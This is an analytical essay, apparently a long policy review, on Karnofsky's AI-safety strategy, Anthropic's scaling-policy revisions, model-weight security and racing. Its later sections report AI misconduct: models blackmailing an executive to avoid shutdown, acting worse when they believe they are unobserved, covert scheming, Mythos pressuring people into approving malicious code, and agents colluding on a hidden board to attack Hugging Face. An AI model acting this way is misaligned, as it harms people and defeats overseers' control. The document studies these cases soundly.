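A critic who commented on Karnofsky's 2026 post doubted that it had achieved much. The critic thought that anyone willing to spend about ten hours could still jailbreak any model, which he considered a small obstacle for someone planning to build a biological weapon. He admitted that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

The policy worked less well as a way to agree on how dangerous the models were. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the tests that researchers could run quickly, but this did not prove they could help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the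 results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

Karnofsky called this gap the "grey zone", and it undermines an important part of the 2023 plan. An if-then commitment depends on everyone being able to see when the "if" has come true. Anthropic could protect its own models as a precaution when it was unsure, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking every other company to do the same.

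The higher levels caused a different problem. People generally understood them to require protection against thieves working for governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without drastically slowing AI development. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. If the company concluded that a model had reached them, it might have to stop work, so its staff had a strong reason to conclude otherwise. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

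### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
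|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic promised to pause, with an escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Protection against chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | The same safeguards, whatever other companies do |
| Protection against theft by governments | A commitment for future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Whatever would keep risk acceptable | A public roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals, which are not binding |
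| Reports on risk | Mainly about individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which can cover models used only inside the company |
| Rivals' precautions | Anthropic could lower its own if rivals did not match them | Anthropic will try to match better ones if the cost is similar |

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. Anthropic also blamed a political climate in which governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably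 need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, started pushing for a new policy the next month and led the work on it. Many people accepted the revision reluctantly, but he was enthusiastic. He thought goals are most effective when they are barely achievable, and compared this to a five-kilometre run, where a runner trying for a personal best will go faster than one trying for the world record.

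He also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire. He expected that, in the political environment of early 2026, people would think Anthropic was deluded, while its rivals raised money and recruited more easily. But he told 80,000 Hours that if he ran an AI company and saw concrete signs that an extremely powerful AI wanted to do harm, he would stop. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade anyone else.

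Karnofsky's point about incentives is a good one, since people judge evidence badly when one answer would shut down their employer. Removing the penalty is one solution, but Anthropic could also have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky thought outside review was promising but too untested to require yet. Reviewers would see very sensitive information, and many suitable people have friends at Anthropic or work at nonprofits that hope for donations from its staff. Version 3.0 therefore requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, though Anthropic said it was already trying it out. Until such reviews are routine, Anthropic, which Karnofsky's wife co-founded, will mostly assess its own risks.

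### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that readers had mistaken it for an unconditional promise. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

The critic who doubted the jailbreak protections thought "impression" was too weak a word. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he argued that no company could protect its weights from governments and that Anthropic would eventually change the requirement, they dismissed him. He called the new version a meaningful breach of a promise but exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he had always found clear and consistent. Another reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about Karnofsky, pointing out that he had written the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

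Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader was willing to, but asked where he had said it beforehand. Others had criticized the policy before the revision. For example, the commenter who mentioned the Seoul commitments had written that the policy did not strictly require a pause, that Anthropic probably would not pause, and that the company had presented the policy misleadingly.

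Critics who took Anthropic's 2023 policy as something close to a firm promise were right, at least for its first year. METR's version of the escape clause would have let a company continue whenever its rivals' work was dangerous enough and nothing else had stopped them. Anthropic's original policy was much stricter, and let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version broadened the clause so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

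Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, initially disliked version 3.0 but later came to view it more favourably. They compared three options for Anthropic. They thought the company would fall behind if it kept and honoured the pledge, and would be tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger if it kept the pledge but relied on the escape clause. They preferred the third option of dropping the pledge, explaining why and publishing more about the risks.

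They still worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a dangerous model, because breaking a pledge attracts more attention than publishing a report that admits a high risk. They also worried that other companies might weaken their policies without publishing anything in return. They thought Anthropic was obliged to do more for regulation, because it had argued that it could not act alone and so needed someone to make the others act too.

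Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, so Karnofsky got the flexibility he wanted. The company also reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met at least one of its new goals almost three months early. By 6 October it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders who look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

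Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have less to hold it to if it resumes releases too soon.

### From company policies to law

In early 2023 Karnofsky was nervous about almost anything governments might do about AI. He wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that governments are "stickier" than companies, because they find it harder to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also thought they leaned too far towards competition with other countries.

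His advice was therefore mostly about preparation. Governments could hire people who understood the risks, pay for alignment research and find out how close other countries were to dangerous AI. He thought they should keep their options open for later regulation and avoid committing to specific rules. He also suggested not putting terrible people in power, and noted that voters could help with this.

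By July 2025, Karnofsky saw no way to make the risk from AI low without government policy playing an important role. He still objected to detailed rules, and Anthropic's later recommendations reflect that objection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that independent bodies, perhaps backed by national regulation, should decide which developers have to make a case that their AI is safe and whether the case is good enough. Karnofsky compared this to the way drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration. Under this approach, the regulator does not have to choose the safety methods in advance, so the rules are less likely to become outdated.

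The laws so far are more modest. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require, or at least encourage, leading developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, which gives it power over the largest developers across a larger market than any American state's.

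Williams and Freund say company frameworks such as Anthropic's were a foundation for all three laws, so governments copied what companies were already doing, as Karnofsky had predicted. But they copied the easier part, and he wrote in 2026 that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious precautions, or a pause when those were missing. The policymakers he dealt with cared a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, and were much more willing to require something companies already did than something nobody had tried.

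If lawmakers copy existing practice, a company that weakens its voluntary policy may also be weakening a future law. Karnofsky also saw a possible benefit, because regulators might conclude from version 3.0 that companies could not keep the risk low by themselves, which he thought was true.

Karnofsky had expected governments to turn company promises into law, but the American federal government has instead collected another set of promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still matter if the companies hire auditors, because a future regulator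 would need people with that experience.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposed principles for AI legislation include risk assessments for commercial models and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He presented these as a minimum and opposed a broad federal law that would override the states. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint. Mowshowitz was less impressed, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate and thinks the company encourages others to race towards more powerful AI while also encouraging them to be responsible.

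Anthropic has also begun to question whether rules about individual models are enough. In its October roadmap, it planned to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

| Step Karnofsky expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rough tests for danger | Happened, but the tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a line |
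| Commitments by leading companies | Happened within months of the first policy, but Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause |
| Pressure on holdouts | Probably happened to some extent, since at least 12 companies now have policies |
| Adoption by governments | Partly happened in California, New York and the EU, mostly as duties to plan and report; the federal accord is voluntary |
| Enforcement in other countries | Has not happened |

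### How much time regulation can buy

The missing last step matters because of Carl Shulman's objection to the playbook. He argued that with fourfold growth a year, a developer outside the rules with one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources could create the same danger in one to two years. Shulman contrasted this with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Campaigns against those technologies cut their use by more than half, and France did not expand nuclear power enough to attract all electricity-intensive industry.

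Suppose the leaders stop and a defector keeps growing. If the defector starts with a share *s* of the leaders' effective computing power and multiplies it by *g* each year, it catches up after log(1/*s*) ÷ log(*g*) years. The last column below assumes progress is twice as fast, so that two years of fourfold growth happen in one.

| Defector's share at the start | Delay with 4-fold growth a year | Delay with 16-fold growth a year |
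|---|---|---|
| One-half | 6 months | 3 months |
| One-quarter | 12 months | 6 months |
| One-sixteenth | 24 months | 12 months |
| One sixty-fourth | 36 months | 18 months |

The top row applies to a company that pauses alone, because its closest rival may have at least half of its resources. Such a pause gains at most six months, and no time if the rival is already level. Shulman's arithmetic therefore supports Karnofsky's doubts about a lone pause more strongly than it counts against regulation. A law that covered every large developer would leave out only much smaller ones, and could gain a year or more.

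Shulman thought that even a few extra months would be worth having. But the delay shrinks as progress speeds up. Anthropic treats a doubling of speed as one sign that AI has begun to automate AI research, which is also when people would most need the time. Karnofsky hopes that safe AI would be doing much of the alignment research by then. If so, more work could get done in a shorter delay.

Governments could gain more time by slowing the defector's growth as well as limiting its size. A defector that starts with one-sixteenth of the leaders' effective computing power, but can only double it each year, needs four years to catch up instead of two. Export controls on chips can help, but they do much less to stop a defector from getting better algorithms through published research or hiring, and they do nothing if it steals a finished model.

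## Information security and careful deployment, 2022 to 2026

A developer could avoid the delay in Shulman's calculation by stealing a finished model, which a skilled thief might copy in days. Karnofsky wanted careful companies to prevent such thefts, and to release their own AI promptly once it was safe so that it could help protect everyone else. By September 2026, protections against the most capable governments had mostly been written down but not put in place. Anthropic and OpenAI had also restricted access to some of their models, because an AI that can find security weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders.

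### What a thief gains

The weights are worth stealing because training an AI costs much more than running it. RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running a model of this kind cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief can also train away whatever made the AI safe, as Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in July 2023. A careful company might therefore make matters worse by building a more powerful AI than the thief could have built alone. The thief would still need chips to run the AI, which would limit a small group much more than a government.

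In the Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky explained why ordinary commercial security would not be enough. A powerful AI is only software, so it is much harder to guard than uranium, and a government might make an enormous effort to steal it. Few companies would pay for protection against that when they could keep selling their product after a theft. He thought it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in alignment, but security work was still getting very little of Open Philanthropy's money in 2025.

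### The objection that nobody can stop a government

A commenter on *Information security considerations for AI and the long term* agreed that security was vital but had little hope of achieving it against hostile governments. AI developers rely on large, complex software packages from many suppliers, who often pay little attention to security. The commenter also worried that security would slow down careful developers.

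Wiblin made a similar objection in the 2023 interview. He suggested that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. He also suggested that perhaps companies should not train such models at all, or should train them inside the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Karnofsky replied that money is not the only obstacle to stealing a model. The theft is difficult, and a government that fails several times may lose months, in which the company could build a better AI. Stealing a model without getting caught is also harder than just stealing it. If governments were already monitoring AI projects, they could watch for thefts and punish them severely. He did not see how refusing to train would help unless everyone in the world refused forever. He thought that if the NSA could keep a model secure,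 a company probably could too, with a lot of effort.

How much those months help depends on what people do with them. Suppose the company makes a major improvement every six months. A thief who needs a week to steal its AI gets one as good as the company's, but a thief who needs six months gets one that is a generation old, so the company keeps its lead. But if the older AI can already cause a catastrophe, the delay helps only if people have used the time to prepare.

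In his June 2023 playbook, Karnofsky added that a thief might not get the full benefit of the weights without also reproducing the tools built around the model, the procedures for using it and the software environment in which it runs. RAND's analysis is less reassuring, because the only other things it listed as necessary to misuse the model were computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. A thief without the company's tools might still end up with a less useful AI, and trying to steal them would bring another risk of getting caught.

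### The objection that companies can simply hire security staff

Karnofsky said the biggest objection he heard was that computer security is an established profession, so AI companies could presumably hire its best people without help from those who worry about catastrophe. He replied that when Open Philanthropy was looking for a security specialist, he had asked a professional in the field to watch for candidates. The professional laughed and said that everyone asked for the same thing, and that all the good people already had exciting, well-paid jobs.

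This reply has probably weakened since 2023. Karnofsky accepted that AI companies might one day be able to hire all the best people, and Anthropic has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. His other reply does not depend on money. He said a company cannot add security at the last moment, because it has to build the right habits and systems years before it needs them.

Karnofsky also thought governments could make companies start early on security. If governments required a licence for very large training runs, security was the first condition he would attach. He said every AI model should arguably be treated as top secret, which would mean painful measures such as keeping the computers that hold it disconnected from outside networks.

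### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave companies and governments a common way to describe how well a model is protected. It defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably stop. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report.

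| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs and more than one proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage of weights only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
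| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
| 5 | The most capable governments in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and eight independent layers |

The upper levels support Karnofsky's claim that protection against governments goes beyond what a business needs. At level 4, a company vets its investors and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. At level 5, its engineers cannot connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a product. Few companies would accept this for commercial reasons alone. RAND's report is not entirely independent support for his view, though, because it thanks Karnofsky among those who helped with its editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

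The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker. Others claimed that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable governments.

They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Such a limit could help because the largest models take up terabytes. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy one terabyte through the connection.

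| Maximum rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | About 3 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | Nearly 4 months |

This limit is one way to get the months that Karnofsky wanted. Some of the experts considered it incredibly useful and thought it would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disruptive. It also doesn't protect other copies of the weights that the company has stored less carefully.

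### What developers claim and what remains unmet

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures against misuse and theft of model weights that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Excerpts from its policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) list the thieves these measures should stop: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The list excludes governments that design new attacks specifically to steal from Anthropic. This standard of protection is closest to RAND's level 3, though the two schemes do not match exactly.

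The December 2025 assessment gave Anthropic 10% on whether it had set measurable targets for containing its models. Anthropic had roughly indicated how much it should spend on containment, but the assessors wanted a threshold that the measures had to meet. Spending is a poor substitute because a company can spend a lot on security and still leave one easy way in.

Two months later, when Anthropic stopped treating protection against theft by governments as its own commitment, it also set itself non-binding security goals. One was "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security (Anthropic, 2026). Another was to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

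Outside estimates also suggest that companies are well short of level 5. According to a summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most were at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. These estimates are rough because companies have good reason to keep their security details private. If the five-year estimate is right, a company that started when RAND published its report in 2024 would not finish until 2029.

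The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first version of a standard for level 5, appeared in May. It was written with leading AI companies, government partners and security experts. It starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, and leaves many other necessary controls for later versions. These long lead times support Karnofsky's point that a company cannot add security overnight. They also show how late the work is, because a company that first reads the standard when it has a dangerous model will not have time to construct new facilities.

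Even if a company protected its model weights perfectly, others could still steal the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge. Researchers carry much of it in their heads and might reveal part of it in a short conversation. A rival who learned it would still have to train a model, so the loss would usually be less sudden than the theft of a finished AI.

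*The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, an undated forum post, says that securing AI against bad actors is highly neglected, except for testing by simulated attack. It says the best-funded area is defence against cyberattacks that use AI. By 2026, AI companies were contributing to that defence by giving security specialists early access to their models.

### Who received Mythos and Astra

Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND report, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was plausible AI models would matter greatly to national security within two years. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, and neither company gave everyone full access to them.

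| Model | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing; Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries |
| Claude Fable, a public version of Mythos | The public, for a few days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its normal safeguards | A broad release from 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, for advanced security work | A small group of testers first, then defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue |

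Anthropic released Fable eight weeks after Mythos. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, the US government forced the company to disable Fable within days, citing national security. Anthropic and others disputed how dangerous it was. In Karnofsky's lists, governments mostly restrain incautious developers, but in this case the government overruled a company that had begun with a restricted release.

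OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

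OpenAI began the broad release two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). That was 27 days after its first warning, whereas Magma, the careful company in Karnofsky's scenario, could delay for at least six months.

The case for releasing Astra relied heavily on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving dangerous help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 1 − 0.915⁸, or about 51%. But real attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate systems that look for misuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

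OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack surrounding computer systems instead of doing an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but one simulated setting does not show that Astra would respect its limits everywhere. The King Lear problem also remains, since an AI may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to misbehave. Such behaviour was already a practical concern. According to an article from the office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, the UK AI Security Institute said that Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code.

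Companies mostly decided for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that a company that only has to convince itself can always find a good enough argument when a release matters to it. He concluded that Anthropic's revised policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releases, and noted that Karnofsky disagreed with him about whether the policy preserved the original aims. The government's action on Fable shows that an outsider can overrule a company's judgement, but it came after Anthropic had released the model.

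### Whether early access helps defenders more than attackers

The restricted releases match part of what Karnofsky hoped for in 2022. Defenders got access to powerful AI before the public did, and some could use it to find flaws before an attacker had anything similar. OpenAI also published a small defensive result. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a test, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

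Two flaws are a very small sample, and finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone repairs it. How many dangerous flaws the organisations in Project Glasswing repaired, and how quickly, would test Karnofsky's hope better than the number of organisations, which shows how widely Anthropic shared Mythos.

Karnofsky had also hoped that wide use of safe AI would protect people, which is harder to achieve when the AI is good at hacking. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. A small company without special access could therefore find Astra less helpful for checking its own software. Loosening the safeguards would give the company more help, but would also help anyone who wanted to attack it.

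The danger here is mainly misuse, which Karnofsky largely left until the last phase of his September 2022 scenario. With Astra, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model at the same time. A LessWrong commenter had warned that misuse might become urgent earlier, and was right about the timing.

80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Much depends on how quickly people install patches. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity* points out that AI can help programmers fix code before they release it, but that a flaw in existing software may require every customer to update. People are often slow to do so. RAND gives the example of criminals who attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012.

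Suppose an AI finds 1,000 flaws in a piece of software, its makers repair 900, and a typical customer installs 80% of the repairs. The customer is then protected from 720 flaws and exposed to 280. This is a great improvement if attackers have to find the remaining flaws by hand, but it helps much less if they have an equally capable AI, because a single flaw may be enough. Early access for defenders therefore works best when the software's makers and users can act before attackers catch up.

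How long that head start lasts depends partly on how well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models' weights. OpenAI can refuse a request or close a suspicious account only while people use Astra through its own systems. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere, without those checks.

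## Avoiding races and demonstrating danger, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their models in 2026 because they had evidence the models were dangerous. Karnofsky had hoped that such evidence would also help with races, since a company that doubts the danger has little reason to slow down until someone demonstrates it. By December 2026 both companies had paused some of their work and several rival executives had called for slower progress, but the companies had not agreed on a pace.

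### Whether developers want to slow down

In December 2022, Karnofsky described a race in which two companies would both love to move slowly and hurry only because each fears the other. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said this was "not at all what's going on in AI". He thought too many developers did not want to slow down, because they did not believe in the risks or did not care about them. He guessed that some people would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time.

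His answer affects whether it is ethical to work at an AI company, as he now does. If everyone in the race would rather go slowly, each person who joins is part of the problem, much like someone who drops litter. Karnofsky accepted this reasoning about litter but not about AI, because most other developers would carry on whatever he did. He compared the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which does not involve cheating on a deal with them.

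Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone who shared his fears left AI development. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He wanted slower progress, but he thought the world would be worse off with only those developers in charge.

Wiblin pointed out that in 2019 the field had far fewer developers, and the leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind were more worried than most of today's newcomers. One of them might have slowed down if the other had. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought the effect would have been moderate and that people would not have done much with the extra time.

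Wiblin also suggested that company leaders might secretly want to slow down. Karnofsky said that this was not his impression, and that he had a fair idea of what many of them said in different settings. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out to be true, and very surprised if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

Karnofsky's view had changed less than the contrast with 2022 suggests. In the June 2023 playbook, he had already written that most people pushing AI forward did not believe in existential risk or did not care about it, and he had explicitly denied that game theory explained their behaviour. The two companies in his 2022 post were hypothetical, and he also warned about incautious developers in that post. He mainly changed how much he expected from deals. Making deals was one of the main tasks of Magma, his imaginary careful company,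 but in 2025 he put more hope in safety measures so cheap that even an unworried company might adopt them.

The best way to slow a developer down depends on why it is hurrying:

| What the developer wants | What might slow it down |
|---|---|
| To go slowly, if it can be sure that its rivals will too | A deal with inspections |
| To race while its rivals go slowly, though it would rather everyone slowed down than nobody | A deal with penalties for cheating |
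| To race, because it doubts that AI is dangerous | Convincing evidence of danger |
| To race, although it accepts that AI is dangerous | A law, or pressure from staff and customers |

If Karnofsky was right in 2025, most developers belong in the bottom two rows, where a deal alone has little effect. That makes threat assessment more important, because evidence could move a company from the third row to the first.

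### The case for a careful company

Karnofsky's argument that leaving the race would barely slow it also supports his employer, Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "not exactly a neutral party", since he is married to Anthropic's president. He added that this was one reason to take the job, because a nonprofit can offer neutrality but nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so the family's stake now has a public price.

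He described three ways a competitive AI company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for other companies to copy. It can also recruit more easily because of its good reputation, which gives rivals a reason to improve theirs. And it can publish information about how its models behave and how people use them, which is useful even if no rival does the same.

The first of these is hard to assess. For example, training methods that rely on people's judgements of an AI's answers spread throughout the industry, but some critics think this happened because the methods make AI more useful to customers, and doubt that they make it safer in the long run. Rivals may adopt a measure for commercial reasons, so its popularity does not show that it reduces risk, although it still can.

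A few years earlier, Karnofsky had not been sure any company could do all this and stay competitive. He thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and behaving like everyone else. By 2025 he believed Anthropic was doing all this while staying competitive, though he warned that this might not last.

The main objection to such a company is that it speeds up the race it wants to make safer. In the playbook, Karnofsky replied that it could keep its effect on the pace small by releasing nothing more advanced than other companies already had. He thought it could still make large profits.

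Anthropic has not clearly followed that advice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay showed restraint, but a company that far ahead is setting the pace as well as keeping up with it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leading company has the most power to pull others towards good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top".

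Mowshowitz replied that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect would be weaker. Neither has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling slightly behind, or how much it speeds up its rivals by staying in front. Karnofsky's thought experiment doesn't settle this either, because it concerns what happens if worried people leave, and a company that stayed in the race without leading it would keep most of them.

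Karnofsky himself warned in the playbook that until AI can actually cause a catastrophe, a company can always argue that it must raise money and move fast now to be able to do good later. He knew of no failsafe way to tell whether the company's leaders would eventually stop.

### Laboratory evidence of deception

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that a single convincing demonstration of an AI hiding its aims could greatly strengthen the case for safety standards. Researchers have since published several demonstrations of deceptive or harmful behaviour by AI systems.

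In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one experiment, an AI managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the AI few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such case in real use.

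They also asked Claude to say whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This is a small version of Karnofsky's King Lear problem, since a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse outside one.

Schoen and colleagues studied deception more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which measured how often OpenAI's models took "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after it was trained against this behaviour. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which itself made them less likely to deceive, so the true improvement may be smaller than measured.

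Neither study seems to have slowed anyone down. A month after the blackmail experiment came out, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10. He told 80,000 Hours that he constantly described the situation as terrifying, but that this did not seem to have much effect. An unworried developer could dismiss the blackmail as the product of an artificial story and take the second study as a sign that training would solve the problem.

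Karnofsky also thought that the most dangerous AI might provide no evidence of danger. Its best strategy could be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. The weakness he saw in this strategy is that developers keep replacing their models. An AI that expected to be replaced might secretly tamper with its successor's training to make it more loyal. He therefore thought people should worry most about opportunities for AI to interfere with the training of other AI.

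Even a real disaster might teach people nothing, because many business customers insist that AI companies delete every record of their conversations. If an AI caused serious harm while working for such a customer, investigators might blame the human user or never learn what had happened. Karnofsky compared this to the uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19. He suggested keeping records in secure storage for a limited time, or offering customers extra usage for sharing some data. He thought this dull work could matter most to people who want strict regulation, since they may be counting on an incident to create support for it.

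### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence that got the most attention came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the real systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could perform cyberattacks. In an investigation published in August, the testing nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

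METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. They do not seem to have been trying to seize power, so the attack was not the work of the patient, hidden kind of AI that Karnofsky feared most. It is closer to his prediction that some AI systems would sometimes act irrationally, causing trouble even when this was a poor strategy. The attack still shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale to do something their developer never asked for.

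METR could reconstruct much of what had happened because records of the agents' messages and reasoning survived. The investigation would have been far harder if the agents had been working for a customer whose records OpenAI deleted.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack supports only the part of this forecast about alignment. He also warned other companies not to treat the attack as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

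### Pauses by individual companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work in the months after the attack:

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | To strengthen safety after the attack |
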